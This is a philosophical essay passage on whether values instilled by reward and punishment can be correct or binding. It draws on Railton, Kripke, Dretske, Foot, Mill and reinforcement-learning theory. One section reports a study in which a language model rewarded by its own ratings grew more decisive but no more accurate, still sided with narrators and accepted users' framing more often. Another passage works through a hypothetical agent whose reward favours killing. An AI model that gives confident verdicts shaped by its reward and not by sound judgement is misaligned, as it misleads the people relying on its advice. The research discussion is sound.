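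The reward also has to arrive soon enough. Suppose Lonnie learns by the temporal-difference rule, with g at 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a consequence's weight by a tenth. The taste of milk is worth 0.4 to him at once, and the illness it causes is worth −1. If the illness comes three steps later, the value of drinking milk settles at 0.4 − 0.9³, or about −0.33, and he learns to avoid it. If it comes thirty steps later, the value settles at 0.4 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.36, and he keeps drinking it. These numbers are invented, but sugar seems to be a real case. It tastes good immediately and does its damage over decades, and Railton notes that consumption keeps rising even in societies where people know it is a health hazard.

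Finally, the feedback must be able to correct mistakes. If Lonnie drank only milk whenever he was ill, and eventually recovered anyway, he might credit the milk. He could discover his mistake only if he sometimes drank something else and noticed the difference. Other people could help by telling him what they have learned, but Railton points out that a culture can also teach people to want things that are bad for them.

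His evidence that the mechanism exists is mostly indirect. If people's wants had never moved towards what they needed, our species would probably have died out. He also says his theory predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than others can, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and can learn by trial and error. These predictions are plausible, but he doesn't claim to have tested them.

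Some of the feedback the truthful child gets tracks what is good for her. If she lies to a friend and the friend finds out, she loses company that she enjoys and probably needs. That loss would work against any praise her parents gave her for successful lies. But her friends can punish only the lies they discover. If a typical lie gains her 0.2 and discovery means a loss of 1, lying benefits her on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. A clumsy liar will therefore learn to be honest, while a skilful one may learn to lie carefully. If a liar's friendships are worse for her even when nobody finds her out, she will not learn that from this feedback.

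### Intuition as a learned skill

In his later work, Railton applied the idea of learning from experience to moral intuitions, the judgements we make without deliberating. Some psychologists trace these to quick, automatic reactions to a situation. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) contrasts this view with research suggesting that the brain's affective system, which produces feelings, is a flexible learning system.

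In a talk summarized in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Railton starts from foraging animals, which learn what to expect in each place and how good or bad it is likely to be. He suggests that we should think of moral cognition in much the same way as other cognition. In *Moral Learning* (2017), he also argues that such learning can lead people to moral views that differ from those of their community.

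If he is right, an intuition can be a kind of competence. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can say why, and it would be foolish to ignore her. After years of friendships, the child may similarly feel uneasy about a remark that is literally true but misleading. Nobody taught her a rule about such remarks, but she has seen how people feel when they discover that someone has misled them.

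Greene (2017) replies that even sophisticated learning can produce intuitions that are systematically misguided. Suppose a boy grows up among adults who stiffen whenever a foreigner walks into the shop. The better he is at learning, the sooner he will feel uneasy around foreigners, and his unease will accurately predict how the adults will react. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers who rely on their intuitions still have to justify trusting them, even if a sophisticated learning system produced them.

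This seems right. But we can use Railton's account to see where to look for such reasons. We trust the nurse because she regularly finds out which of her patients got worse. The boy finds out what the adults around him feel, but may never find out whether the foreigners had done anything to deserve those feelings.

### From one person's good to morality

What is good for one person may be bad for others. One of Railton's examples is a factory worker who becomes a manager. He is now less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he once wanted managers to be, and his former workmates confide in him less. His new attitudes may well suit his interests in the new job, but they are hardly a moral improvement.

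Railton therefore gives a separate account of moral rightness. Roughly, what is right is what it would be rational to approve of if we had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He thinks societies can get feedback about this too. When a society neglects a group's interests, the group is likely to be dissatisfied, and morale and respect for authority may decline even if everyone still believes the society is just. If the group can organise, it will press others to take its interests into account. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudalism and movements for the vote and for collective bargaining.

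This feedback is much weaker than Lonnie's. Lonnie's own stomach hurts when he drinks the wrong thing, but a slave owner who is wrong about slavery gets richer while other people suffer. The people he harms may be too scattered or frightened to resist, or their upbringing may have taught them not to want what they lack. Children and future generations cannot organise at all. Railton himself points out that plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years, and he expects that where some people have much more power than others, the dominant moral views will probably be unfair.

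The same problem affects praise, since powerful people can offer others more rewards. A landowner can give jobs and favours to deferential tenants, who may come to see deference as a virtue and teach it to their children. Their belief would then reflect what is good for the landowner.

Railton expects moral norms to be most reliable where nearly everyone can harm others and nearly everyone gains from restraint, as with violence, theft and broken promises. He expects them to be less reliable about slavery, caste, relations between men and women, and what we owe to strangers. This suggests that the child's upbringing is a better guide to some lies than to others. Friends her own age can stop trusting her if she deceives them. Adults who tell convenient lies to small children get very little feedback, so what she has learned about those lies may deserve less confidence.

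This depends on ambitious claims about history. An opponent could say that hunger and anger are enough to explain a rebellion, whether or not anyone was treated unjustly. Railton himself calls his historical explanations sketchy, one-sided and simple-minded, and admits that they are too general to favour his theory over similar ones.

He also accepts that moral facts need not bind everyone. He says it could be true that he ought to be more generous even if this would serve none of his aims or interests. On this view Caligula's tortures are wrong, which weak objectivity alone could not establish. But Caligula may still have no reason to stop if stopping would serve none of his ends.

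### Reward without the good

An accidental discovery by James Olds, working with Peter Milner at McGill University, provides some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement can stop tracking what is good for an animal. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open space and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. The researchers then put rats in a Skinner box, where the rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever.

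In the experiment reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954), rats pressed a lever continually for nothing more than a brief pulse of current to the septal area, a region deep in the brain (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a 1956 article by Olds cited in a textbook caption (Macmillan, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*).

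The electrode gives the rat the reinforcing effect that food or company might normally have, whether or not the rat is getting anything it needs. Timing is not the problem, since the pulse arrives at once. The feedback doesn't correct the mistake, because every press brings another pulse. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner called the discovery an important step but noted "puzzling differences" between behaviour reinforced in this way and behaviour reinforced with food.

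A rat could press a lever thousands of times for something it barely enjoys. Olds called the regions "pleasure centers" in the title of his 1956 article, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain produces wanting and liking in partly separate ways. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses such reactions as a sign of liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek out food, even if they are starving, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat eagerly without making them seem to like the food any more.

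If wanting can grow without any increase in liking, as Berridge thinks it does in addiction, that is a problem for Railton's mechanism as well as for Skinner's theory. In Railton's example, Lonnie's wants improve because he keeps wanting what leads to satisfactory results. But when a person's wanting grows without more liking, her wants can move away from what satisfies her even while she gets plenty of feedback.

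Praise can fail in a more ordinary way, because it tracks the praiser's approval, and so tracks what is good for a child only as far as that approval does. Suppose a father praises his son for never complaining, and the boy learns to keep quiet about an earache until the infection is serious. The praise came at once and depended on the boy's silence, so it was an excellent guide to what his father admired. If the father had cared more about the boy's health than about toughness, he might have praised him for speaking up.

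### A model that rewards its own arguments

It is hard to measure how well the rewards in a person's upbringing track what is good for them, because nobody records them all. Researchers can measure this in a language model because they can record all its rewards. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas and used its own ratings of its arguments as the reward. They hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model judge better.

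The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. Before using them, they checked with a logic program that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. They asked the model to argue about each dilemma from five ethical theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism, which made 780 tasks. For each task, the model wrote eight answers and compared every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The training then made the model more likely to write the kind of answer it had preferred.

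The model had some ability to judge arguments before the training. When the researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it chose consistently in about two thirds of them, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument that human raters had preferred.

They then tested its moral judgement on material it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
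| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgement did not improve. In a conflict between two people, it still often sided with whoever was telling the story. It accepted users' assumptions slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables.

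De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style they measured. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one, and that the user's premise is the easiest to use. Consistency was also easy to get without training. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

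In this experiment the reward depended on how good an argument seemed to the model, and no outside feedback could show when a persuasive argument had led to a bad verdict. A child who felt proud whenever she gave a firm answer to a moral question might develop in a similar way. Her answers would become firmer and might become more consistent, but they would be no more likely to be right.

The study has important limits. The researchers trained only one small model, with one run for each version of the method, though two variations gave the same general pattern. No people rated the trained model's arguments. The fable test counts only one moral as correct, though readers may reasonably disagree about what a fable means. The researchers also didn't try the same training with an independent judge, so the problem may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from self-reward.

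### Whether health is good is already a value judgement

A sceptic could accept everything Railton says about Lonnie's body and still ask why we should think recovering is good for him. Street gave naturalists a similar reply.

Railton makes a value judgement when he claims that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want. He doesn't also assume that health is good. Imagine a pilgrim who is as dehydrated as Lonnie but believes that thirst brings him closer to God. If he would still want to be thirsty after learning everything there is to know, then on Railton's account clear liquids may not be good for him.

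Railton accepts that he cannot prove this definition, and that people can always ask whether something that fits it is really good. He thinks we should judge it by whether it captures a recognisable idea of goodness, makes sense of why people care about what is good for them, and contributes to theories that explain their behaviour. The definition does fairly well on the second test. If Lonnie discovered that, knowing all the facts, he would not want himself to want the milk, he would probably count this against the milk, even if logic didn't require him to care.

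Moore's question is also harder to press against Railton than against Skinner. A smoker would sound strange asking, "I know I would want myself to stop if I fully understood what smoking does to me, but would stopping be good for me?" She could still ask it, though, because her fully informed self might have wants she finds repulsive, and Railton admits that some people may have objective interests in cruel things. An informed self may also keep desires that came from a bad upbringing, a possibility the philosopher Richard Brandt took seriously in his work on informed desire.

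The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks we can learn what goodness is from feedback alone. But it does not restore step 2 of the sceptical argument. If Railton is right about what is good for Lonnie, then reinforcement sometimes tracks it. The dispute is then about whether Railton's definition is correct.

### The hedonist's retreat

Some hedonists, who think that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, try to avoid this dispute. They accept debunking arguments against other values but exempt the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad. They say that we may value honesty because we were brought up to, but that anyone in agony can tell it is bad by feeling it, without having been taught.

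But natural selection can explain this belief as easily as any other. Railton expects evolution to have favoured creatures that feel pleasure when they do what helps them survive and pain when they do what harms them. A creature that enjoyed being burnt would not have survived long. We would therefore be drawn to pleasure and recoil from pain whether or not either had objective value.

As the hedonist can point out, someone in agony could hardly be mistaken about how it feels. The sceptic can accept this and still doubt that agony is objectively bad, since a person who feels strongly that her pain must stop would feel the same if there were no objective values.

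The hedonist could say instead that this belief does not depend on luck. A child raised next door might have learned different views about white lies, but she would still have hated being burnt. That is an advantage over beliefs that vary from one home to another. But it doesn't make our having the belief evidence that it is true, since evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true.

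A more modest hedonist could say that agony is bad for a person because of how much she minds it. Debunking arguments do not threaten this claim, since her minding is part of what makes it true. But the child also minds losing her friends' trust, so the same argument could defend the value of things other than pleasure. A hedonist who wants a moral theory, and not only advice about how to enjoy life, must also claim that a stranger's agony is as bad as one's own, and nobody can learn that from how agony feels.

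## Whether training can create a standard of correctness

Railton's account can reassure the truthful child only if some things were good for her before anyone trained her. But training may also create a standard where there was none. A child who learns English could have learned French just as easily, and nothing about dogs makes "dog" a better word for them than "chien". Once she speaks English, though, she makes a mistake if she calls a cat a dog. Perhaps honesty is similar. Her parents could have taught her the opposite, as step 2 of the sceptical argument claims, but now that they have taught her honesty, there is something for her to get right or wrong. Step 3 would then be false.

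This reply works only if the correct thing for her to do sometimes differs from what she is disposed to do. A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way in particular circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when it falls. If everything she was disposed to do were correct, she could never act wrongly, and a value that nobody can violate requires nothing of anyone. The learning rules that help explain her honesty describe only how rewards change her dispositions. If owning up has a value of 0.9 for her, she will probably own up, but it doesn't follow that she should.

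### Kripke on addition

The best-known argument that dispositions cannot supply a standard of correctness is about arithmetic. Saul Kripke presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Philosophers often attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" because it is unclear whether either man accepted all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the argument as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about what our words mean or what our thoughts are about.

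Suppose a girl has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition.

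Guardo's *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms* lists three arguments that Kripke gave against the natural answer, that she was disposed to say 125. One is that her dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their total, even though it is still the correct answer.

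Another problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes. If the girl usually forgets to carry, she is disposed to say that 68 + 57 is 115. We want to say she is adding badly. But if her dispositions settle what she means, then she means an operation for which 115 is the right answer, and she has made no mistake.

Kripke's third argument would apply even to someone who never made mistakes and never ran out of time. Her dispositions determine what she *will* say when someone asks for 68 + 57. But if she means addition, she *should* say 125, and we can't infer that from a prediction about her behaviour.

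A defender of dispositions could appeal to what the girl would say in ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke doubted that anyone knows what a person with such a memory would do. We could stipulate that in ideal conditions she gives the answers that fit what she means, but that assumes the fact about meaning we were trying to explain.

The truthful child's upbringing leaves the same kind of gap. Her parents scolded her for perhaps a few hundred lies. Those scoldings fit the rule "don't lie", but they also fit "don't lie if anyone could find out". Her parents only scold lies they discover, so both rules predict the same scoldings, and Nichols's account of how children infer rules gives her no basis for choosing between them. If she tells a lie at fourteen that nobody could discover, the record of scoldings doesn't show whether she has broken the rule she learned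 or followed one with an exception in it. Her parents may have told her that it is wrong to lie even when nobody would know, but Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that these words cover the new case.

This puzzle is serious, but it applies to arithmetic as much as to morality. If it shows that there is no correct way for the child to carry on being honest, it also shows that there is no correct answer to 68 + 57. Few people who read Kripke conclude that 5 would have been as good an answer as 125. If something makes 125 correct, perhaps the same sort of thing makes it correct for the child to own up.

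Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the girl makes it true that she means addition, but he describes when other people may say that she does. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that we can judge that someone means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do. A person considered alone would have nobody to agree or disagree with, so on this view there can be no private language. Other people also praise and scold, so they may be able to supply the standard that the child's own dispositions cannot.

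### Sellars on trained patterns

Wilfrid Sellars discusses a related problem in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). It seems that to learn a language, a child has to learn its rules. If learning the rules means understanding and obeying them, she needs a language in which to understand them, and that language will have rules too, so she could never start. But if she only happens to behave as the rules require, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity, it is hard to see why her behavior would be correct or any departure from it a mistake.

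Sellars looked for something between following a pattern intentionally and matching it by accident. Bees perform a dance that leads other bees to nectar. They don't intend to follow the steps, but their movements fit the pattern because natural selection favoured bees whose movements did. Training can shape people's behaviour in the same way. In *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Auerbach quotes a 1974 passage in which Sellars describes behaviour that fits a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced".

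A two-year-old who knocks over a cup might say "I spilled it" without any idea that people ought to say what is true. Her parents do know this rule, and they respond to what she says until her remarks mostly fit it. If she then says the cat spilled a cup that she knocked over, she has departed from the pattern that explains why she talks about spills at all. That gives us some reason to call her remark a mistake, even though she wasn't trying to follow a rule.

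Sellars later distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. Clocks ought to chime on the quarter hour, but a clock can't obey this rule, so its owner ought to fix it if it chimes late. Similarly, the rule that small children ought to speak truthfully is at first one for their parents to act on. An older child understands the rule, corrects herself, and may teach it to children of her own.

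This stops the regress for the child, but only because her parents already grasp the rule. They learned it from people who grasped it, and Sellars needs to explain how the first teachers could have had a rule to teach. The theory also works equally well for bad rules. A gang of pickpockets could train a boy to lie to the police, and if he blurted out the truth, he would depart from the pattern they trained into him.

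### Communities that reward and punish

Perhaps norms could begin without a teacher who understands them. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) discusses a proposal drawn from John Haugeland, who imagined creatures that tend to copy one another and to suppress behaviour that differs from the rest. None of them has to know any rules. On this view, a norm exists wherever members of a community reward one way of behaving and punish departures from it.

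Brandom illustrates the idea with a tribe whose members must show a leaf from a certain kind of tree before they enter a particular hut. The others beat anyone who goes in without one. A man who enters without a leaf may have been disposed to do so all his life, but by the tribe's norm he has made a mistake. On this proposal, then, what one person is disposed to do can differ from what is correct.

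Brandom objects that people can also punish and reward incorrectly. Suppose the man showed the right leaf, but it was dusk and the others mistook it for the wrong one and beat him. If the norm forbids whatever the tribe punishes, he broke it by showing the right leaf. But if he did not deserve the beating, the norm is not simply a matter of what the tribe punishes.

Suppose a child tells a convincing lie about her homework, and her father praises her for being honest. The praise reinforces the lie as effectively as any other praise would, because the learning rule depends only on how rewarding the praise is. But her father has made a mistake, and he would admit it if he found out she had lied.

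Adding a second layer, so that a beating is incorrect if the tribe would punish people for giving it, doesn't help, because the tribe could also make mistakes about which beatings to punish. A third layer would have the same problem. If we stop at some layer and say that the tribe's dispositions determine what is correct, Kripke's arguments apply to those dispositions. The tribe has dealt with finitely many leaves, so its past behavior fits more than one rule, and all its members might be disposed to misidentify a leaf at dusk.

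The sanctions account also has the same problem as Hocutt's view that morality depends on what other people find it reinforcing to encourage. If everyone in a town shuns people who report the mayor's thefts, we cannot use the town's punishments to judge whether it is punishing the right people.

Brandom accepts that there are norms at every level, and does not try to explain them in terms of behaviour that involves none. He points out that a community's punishments may themselves change what someone is allowed to do. A man who enters the hut without a leaf might lose his right to attend a festival, and we can't describe this punishment without talking about rights. Critics object that this makes his account circular. It may still be a good description of how norms depend on one another, but it doesn't show that reward and punishment alone can create them.

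### Dretske on what learning is for

Fred Dretske tried to find a standard of correctness inside a single learner, without relying on a community. His theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts from indication, as when smoke indicates fire. As the philosopher Stephen Stich outlines it, an animal has an internal state C that indicates some condition F. At first C has no effect on a movement M. Through conditioning, C comes to cause M *because* C indicates F, and from then on C has the function of indicating F.

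Dretske uses conditioning to explain how a brain state can be mistaken. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking a key, but only when a light is red. Some state of its brain is active when the light is red, and the food makes that state trigger pecking. The state now has the function of indicating a red light. If an orange light later sets it off, it has failed to perform that function, just as a heart fails to perform its function when it stops pumping. Dretske calls this failure misrepresentation.

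The truthful child may have a state that makes her hesitate when she is about to deceive someone. If scolding linked that state to hesitation because the state indicated deception, then its function is to indicate deception, and it fails when she misleads a friend without noticing. How she is disposed to react would then differ from how she ought to react, and this difference would come entirely from her own learning.

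A child's early sense that she is deceiving someone probably indicated several things. By Dretske's definition, a state C indicates F only if, given the background conditions, F is certain to hold whenever C occurs. The child's sense can hardly be that reliable. If we accept less than certainty, we have to choose between the things it roughly indicated. Suppose it occurred 100 times during her childhood, 90 times when she was about to deceive someone and 97 times when she was about to say something an adult would scold her for. Going by the correlation alone, we should conclude that its function is to indicate that she is about to say something she would be scolded for. It would then be working correctly when it does not occur before a lie that nobody will discover.

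Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Such a theory might select one function based on which correlation explains why the link formed. For the child, that again seems to favour the scoldings, since they did the reinforcing.

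Even a theory that settled this would leave open how functions relate to reasons. In Olds and Milner's rats, some brain state presumably indicated where the lever was, and the electrical pulses recruited that state to cause pressing. The state performed its function well every time a rat pressed the lever. The same is true of whatever state in the trained pickpocket indicates that a policeman has looked away. We can say that such a state is working properly without thinking that the rat or the boy has any reason to act on it.

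### Which parts of a learning system can be right or good

The standard is easier to locate in a computer program that learns by reinforcement, because programmers specify how the rewards work. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask how words like "right" and "good" apply to such a program. The program has a set of possible situations and a set of possible actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the program tries to learn a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

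They first treat the reward as what is in the program's own interest, then suggest that morality would need a separate reward function with the same structure. In both cases, they find that different kinds of evaluation apply to different parts of the system.

| Part of the system | Good or bad | Right or wrong | Fitting or unfitting | A reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a situation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
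| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward signal | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An action can be bad when considered alone and still be right. Suppose owning up earns a child a reward of −1 now, because she is scolded, and 3 later, because her mother trusts her more. Owning up belongs to the optimal policy despite the negative immediate reward, so it is what she ought to do by that reward function. Knoks and Slavkovik don't call rewards right, because the reward signal comes in degrees while an action is simply right or wrong. They consider treating the fact that an action earns a positive reward as a reason for it, and the fact that it earns a negative one as a reason against it.

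The entry for fitting actions is less convincing. Knoks and Slavkovik explain fittingness as responding for the right reasons. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but giving it because most doctors have brown eyes is not. But a policy specifies only which action to take. Two children who both own up, one because she cares about her mother and the other because she likes the sound of her own voice, could have identical policies.

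They raise another problem with treating rewards as reasons. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, and they seem to differ in kind, but a reward signal is a single number. Smoking is good for someone because it gives her immediate pleasure and bad for her because it damages her health. If the pleasure counts for 2 and the damage for −3, the program receives −1. It would receive the same −1 for something that was slightly unpleasant and had no other effects.

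A single total reward can hide reasons that matter afterwards. In a case that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise is still a reason to meet the friend, and it helps to explain why he feels he should apologise. If saving the child adds 10 to the reward and breaking the promise subtracts 2, the total of 8 doesn't show that he has anything to apologise for.

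One solution is to use a separate reward function for each value. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer an approach of this kind by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which a program first does as well as it can by the most important value, then by the next, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik still object that this ranks the values in the same order in every situation. The child's welfare matters more than the promise when she is drowning, but some promises matter more than a small benefit to a child. People seem to judge this case by case, which the approach doesn't allow.

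### Two reward functions

Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the reward function supplies a standard only together with an implicit instruction to maximise the reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between telling the truth and lying, and reward function R gives 2 for telling the truth and 1 for lying. A policy of lying half the time is wrong by R, because it earns an average of 1.5 per choice, while always telling the truth earns 2.

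An agent can be wrong by R even if all its rewards came from R. Suppose R gives 1 for lying and 2 for honesty. The agent starts by giving both actions a value of 0, chooses whichever has the higher value, and learns at a rate of 0.3. If it happens to lie first, the value of lying rises to 0.3 while the value of honesty stays at 0. It therefore keeps lying, and the value of lying rises towards 1. It never tries honesty, so it never learns that honesty is rewarded more. It ends up with a settled disposition to lie, although by R it ought to tell the truth.

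An agent's dispositions can differ from what is correct by the reward function that trained it. But we know what that function is only because someone wrote it down, and we can't always recover such a function from an agent's behaviour. Whatever an agent does, there is a reward function that gives 2 for doing exactly that and 1 for everything else, and by that function the agent never makes a mistake. Kripke made a related point about adding machines. Whether one has broken down depends on what its designer meant it to calculate.

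Now let R′ reverse the scores, giving 1 for honesty and 2 for lying. An agent that always lies is right by R′ and wrong by R. We cannot use R to choose between the two functions, or to show that R itself is wrong, because R scores honesty and lying, not reward functions.

We could treat the choice of a reward function as another action and score it by the behaviour it would lead to. By R, adopting R is worth 2, because it would lead to honesty, and adopting R′ is worth 1. By R′, the scores are reversed, so each function ranks itself first. A third function could rank R above R′, but a fourth could rank them the other way. Asking which function is "right" does not help if one person uses that word to mean best by R and another uses it to mean best by R′. Even the instruction to maximise needs support from outside R, since an agent that tried to *minimise* the same numbers would be correct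 to lie.

Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example by David Abel and colleagues in which following a reward function has a terrible result. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can do either immediately, or first ask someone which is ethical. Baking earns 1 if it is the ethical choice, and killing earns 3 if it is. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the wrong choice earns nothing, and asking does not reduce the reward, then baking immediately earns 0.5 on average, killing immediately earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2.

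If the agent asks whether killing is ethical and the answer is yes, then by this reward function it ought to kill three people. Knoks and Slavkovik call the moral theory behind the example very odd, and nobody would defend the killings by citing their reward of 3. When we reject this function, we must be judging it by some other standard. The sceptic will say that our upbringing gave us that standard too, and so far nothing about R or R′ shows otherwise.

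### Having a standard and having authority

Trained standards are quite common. In Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary doesn't take this back when he learns that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Similarly, the rule that third-person invitations should be answered in the third person still applies to a guest who thinks it is nonsense. By contrast, if we tell a traveller to take a certain train and then discover that he isn't going home after all, we have to take back our advice.

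Foot says that a background of teaching allows us to use "should" as the secretary does. If so, teaching can make it true that someone has broken a rule even when he has no wish to follow it. That is enough to reject step 3 of the sceptical argument if step 3 means that the truthful child has no standard to meet. But the argument was also about whether her value is binding, that is, whether it gives her a reason to act. A standard has authority over someone only if it is binding in this sense, and the departing club member may have no reason to keep ladies out of the smoking room.

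In the same paper, Foot argues that a man who rejects morality can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency. She thinks irrational people are those who defeat their own purposes, and lying may serve his purposes very well, so he need not be irrational either. But a man who cares about honesty wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours, so he has a reason to tell the truth even on a rare occasion when no good seems likely to come of it.

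On this view, the truthful child also has a reason not to lie, but it comes from what she cares about, not from her parents having trained her to meet a standard. If she stopped caring, her lies would be just as wrong by that standard, but she might no longer have any reason to avoid them.

Foot later changed her mind. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says that in 1972 she still took it for granted that reasons had to be based on an agent's desires. According to Voorhoeve, in *The Grammar of Goodness*, she came to think that we cannot sensibly ask whether it is rational to act morally, because this is like asking why we should do what is rational. Reasons have to end somewhere, and she thought they had already ended by that point.

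If Foot is right, a child who asks why she should be honest is asking for a further reason where none is needed. But the pickpockets could say the same to their apprentice when he asks why he should steal. Foot therefore needs to explain why reasons come to an end with honesty and not with theft. Training cannot explain the difference, because the child and the apprentice were both trained.

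## Whether a value binds someone who knows it was conditioned

The truthful child and the pickpockets' apprentice could each find out exactly how reward and punishment gave them their values. The child might stay honest with a clear conscience, while the apprentice might feel that his teachers had tricked him. If people abandon some values when they learn where those values came from, the values they keep may have authority partly because they survive that discovery. Mill came to this idea by watching his own values fail.

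### Mill's crisis

Mill's *Autobiography* describes an education that his father based on a theory of association. The theory held that we love or hate things because we associate pleasant or painful ideas with them, so a good education should attach pleasure to whatever benefits people in general and pain to whatever harms them. Mill's teachers relied on praise, blame, reward and punishment to do this. *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, a volume of his collected works, calls the results "states of conditioning", in modern terms.

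The education produced a young man who wanted above all to reform the world. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and already in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for happened at once. He realised he would not be, and for months hardly anything gave him pleasure.

Mill blamed the way he had acquired his values. He did not doubt that praise and blame could create lifelong desires, but he thought the ties they create are artificial. Someone who habitually analyses her own mind learns to separate ideas that merely happened to occur together. This habit wears away her feelings, but it strengthens her grasp of causes and effects, which are connected in nature whatever she feels about them.

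Suppose the truthful child analyses her dislike of lying in this way. She connects lies with her mother's angry face, and sees that this connection depended on her mother. She also connects lies with friends who stop trusting her, and that connection survives the analysis better. But knowing that lies destroy trust will not make her honest unless she still wants to be trusted. Mill was left "with a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail" because he knew how to pursue his ends but no longer wanted them.

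He concluded that such associations last only if teachers make them practically unbreakable before the pupil begins to analyse, a method that would work equally well for the pickpockets.

Mill's crisis is weak evidence that analysis caused the damage. Music gave him no relief either, though he had loved it since childhood and never suggests that anyone's praise had taught him to. Depression seems a better explanation, since it takes away natural pleasures as well as artificial ones. He began to recover when he cried over a passage in the French writer Marmontel's memoirs about a boy comforting his family after his father's death. In 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems convinced him that analysis is no danger to people who also cultivate their feelings, and he went on both analysing and caring about reform.

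In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that moral feelings are natural even though they are acquired, just as it is natural for people to speak and build cities though they have to learn how. He admits that early training can give almost any absurd or harmful idea the authority of conscience. But when people analyse what they were taught, a wholly artificial association tends to give way, while one that fits a powerful natural feeling can last. He thinks morality fits such a feeling, our desire to be in unity with other people. This desire grows as people cooperate, because those who deal with one another as equals have to take one another's interests into account. A person who feels it strongly thinks she would be worse off without it, and does not regard it as a superstition left over from her education.

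This might supply the difference between honesty and theft that Foot's later view needed. If the apprentice's pride in stealing depends only on the gang's cheers, it may fade once he understands this, while the child's honesty fits her wish to live openly with other people. But the apprentice may also be loyal to the gang, and loyalty is a social feeling too. Mill expected civilisation to widen such feelings until they included everyone. Even if he was right, people have other natural feelings, such as vengefulness, that could support a worse morality just as firmly.

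Mill also explains a value's binding force psychologically. He says it consists in a mass of feeling that we have to break through to do wrong, and that we will probably meet again as remorse. He accepts that it has no hold on people who lack the feeling. Some of his opponents feared that anyone who saw her conscience as only a feeling would ignore it whenever it was inconvenient. Mill replied that people who believe duty is an objective reality silence their consciences just as easily. He may well be right, but that is only a claim about what people will do. The child wanted to know whether she has a reason to own up, and she could feel a great deal of remorse without having one.

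### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt devised a more exact test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the test applies to desires for things a person wants for their own sake. The person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise. Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy, although it is not the treatment of that name. He thought we could talk about rational desires instead of using the word "good" and lose nothing worth saying.

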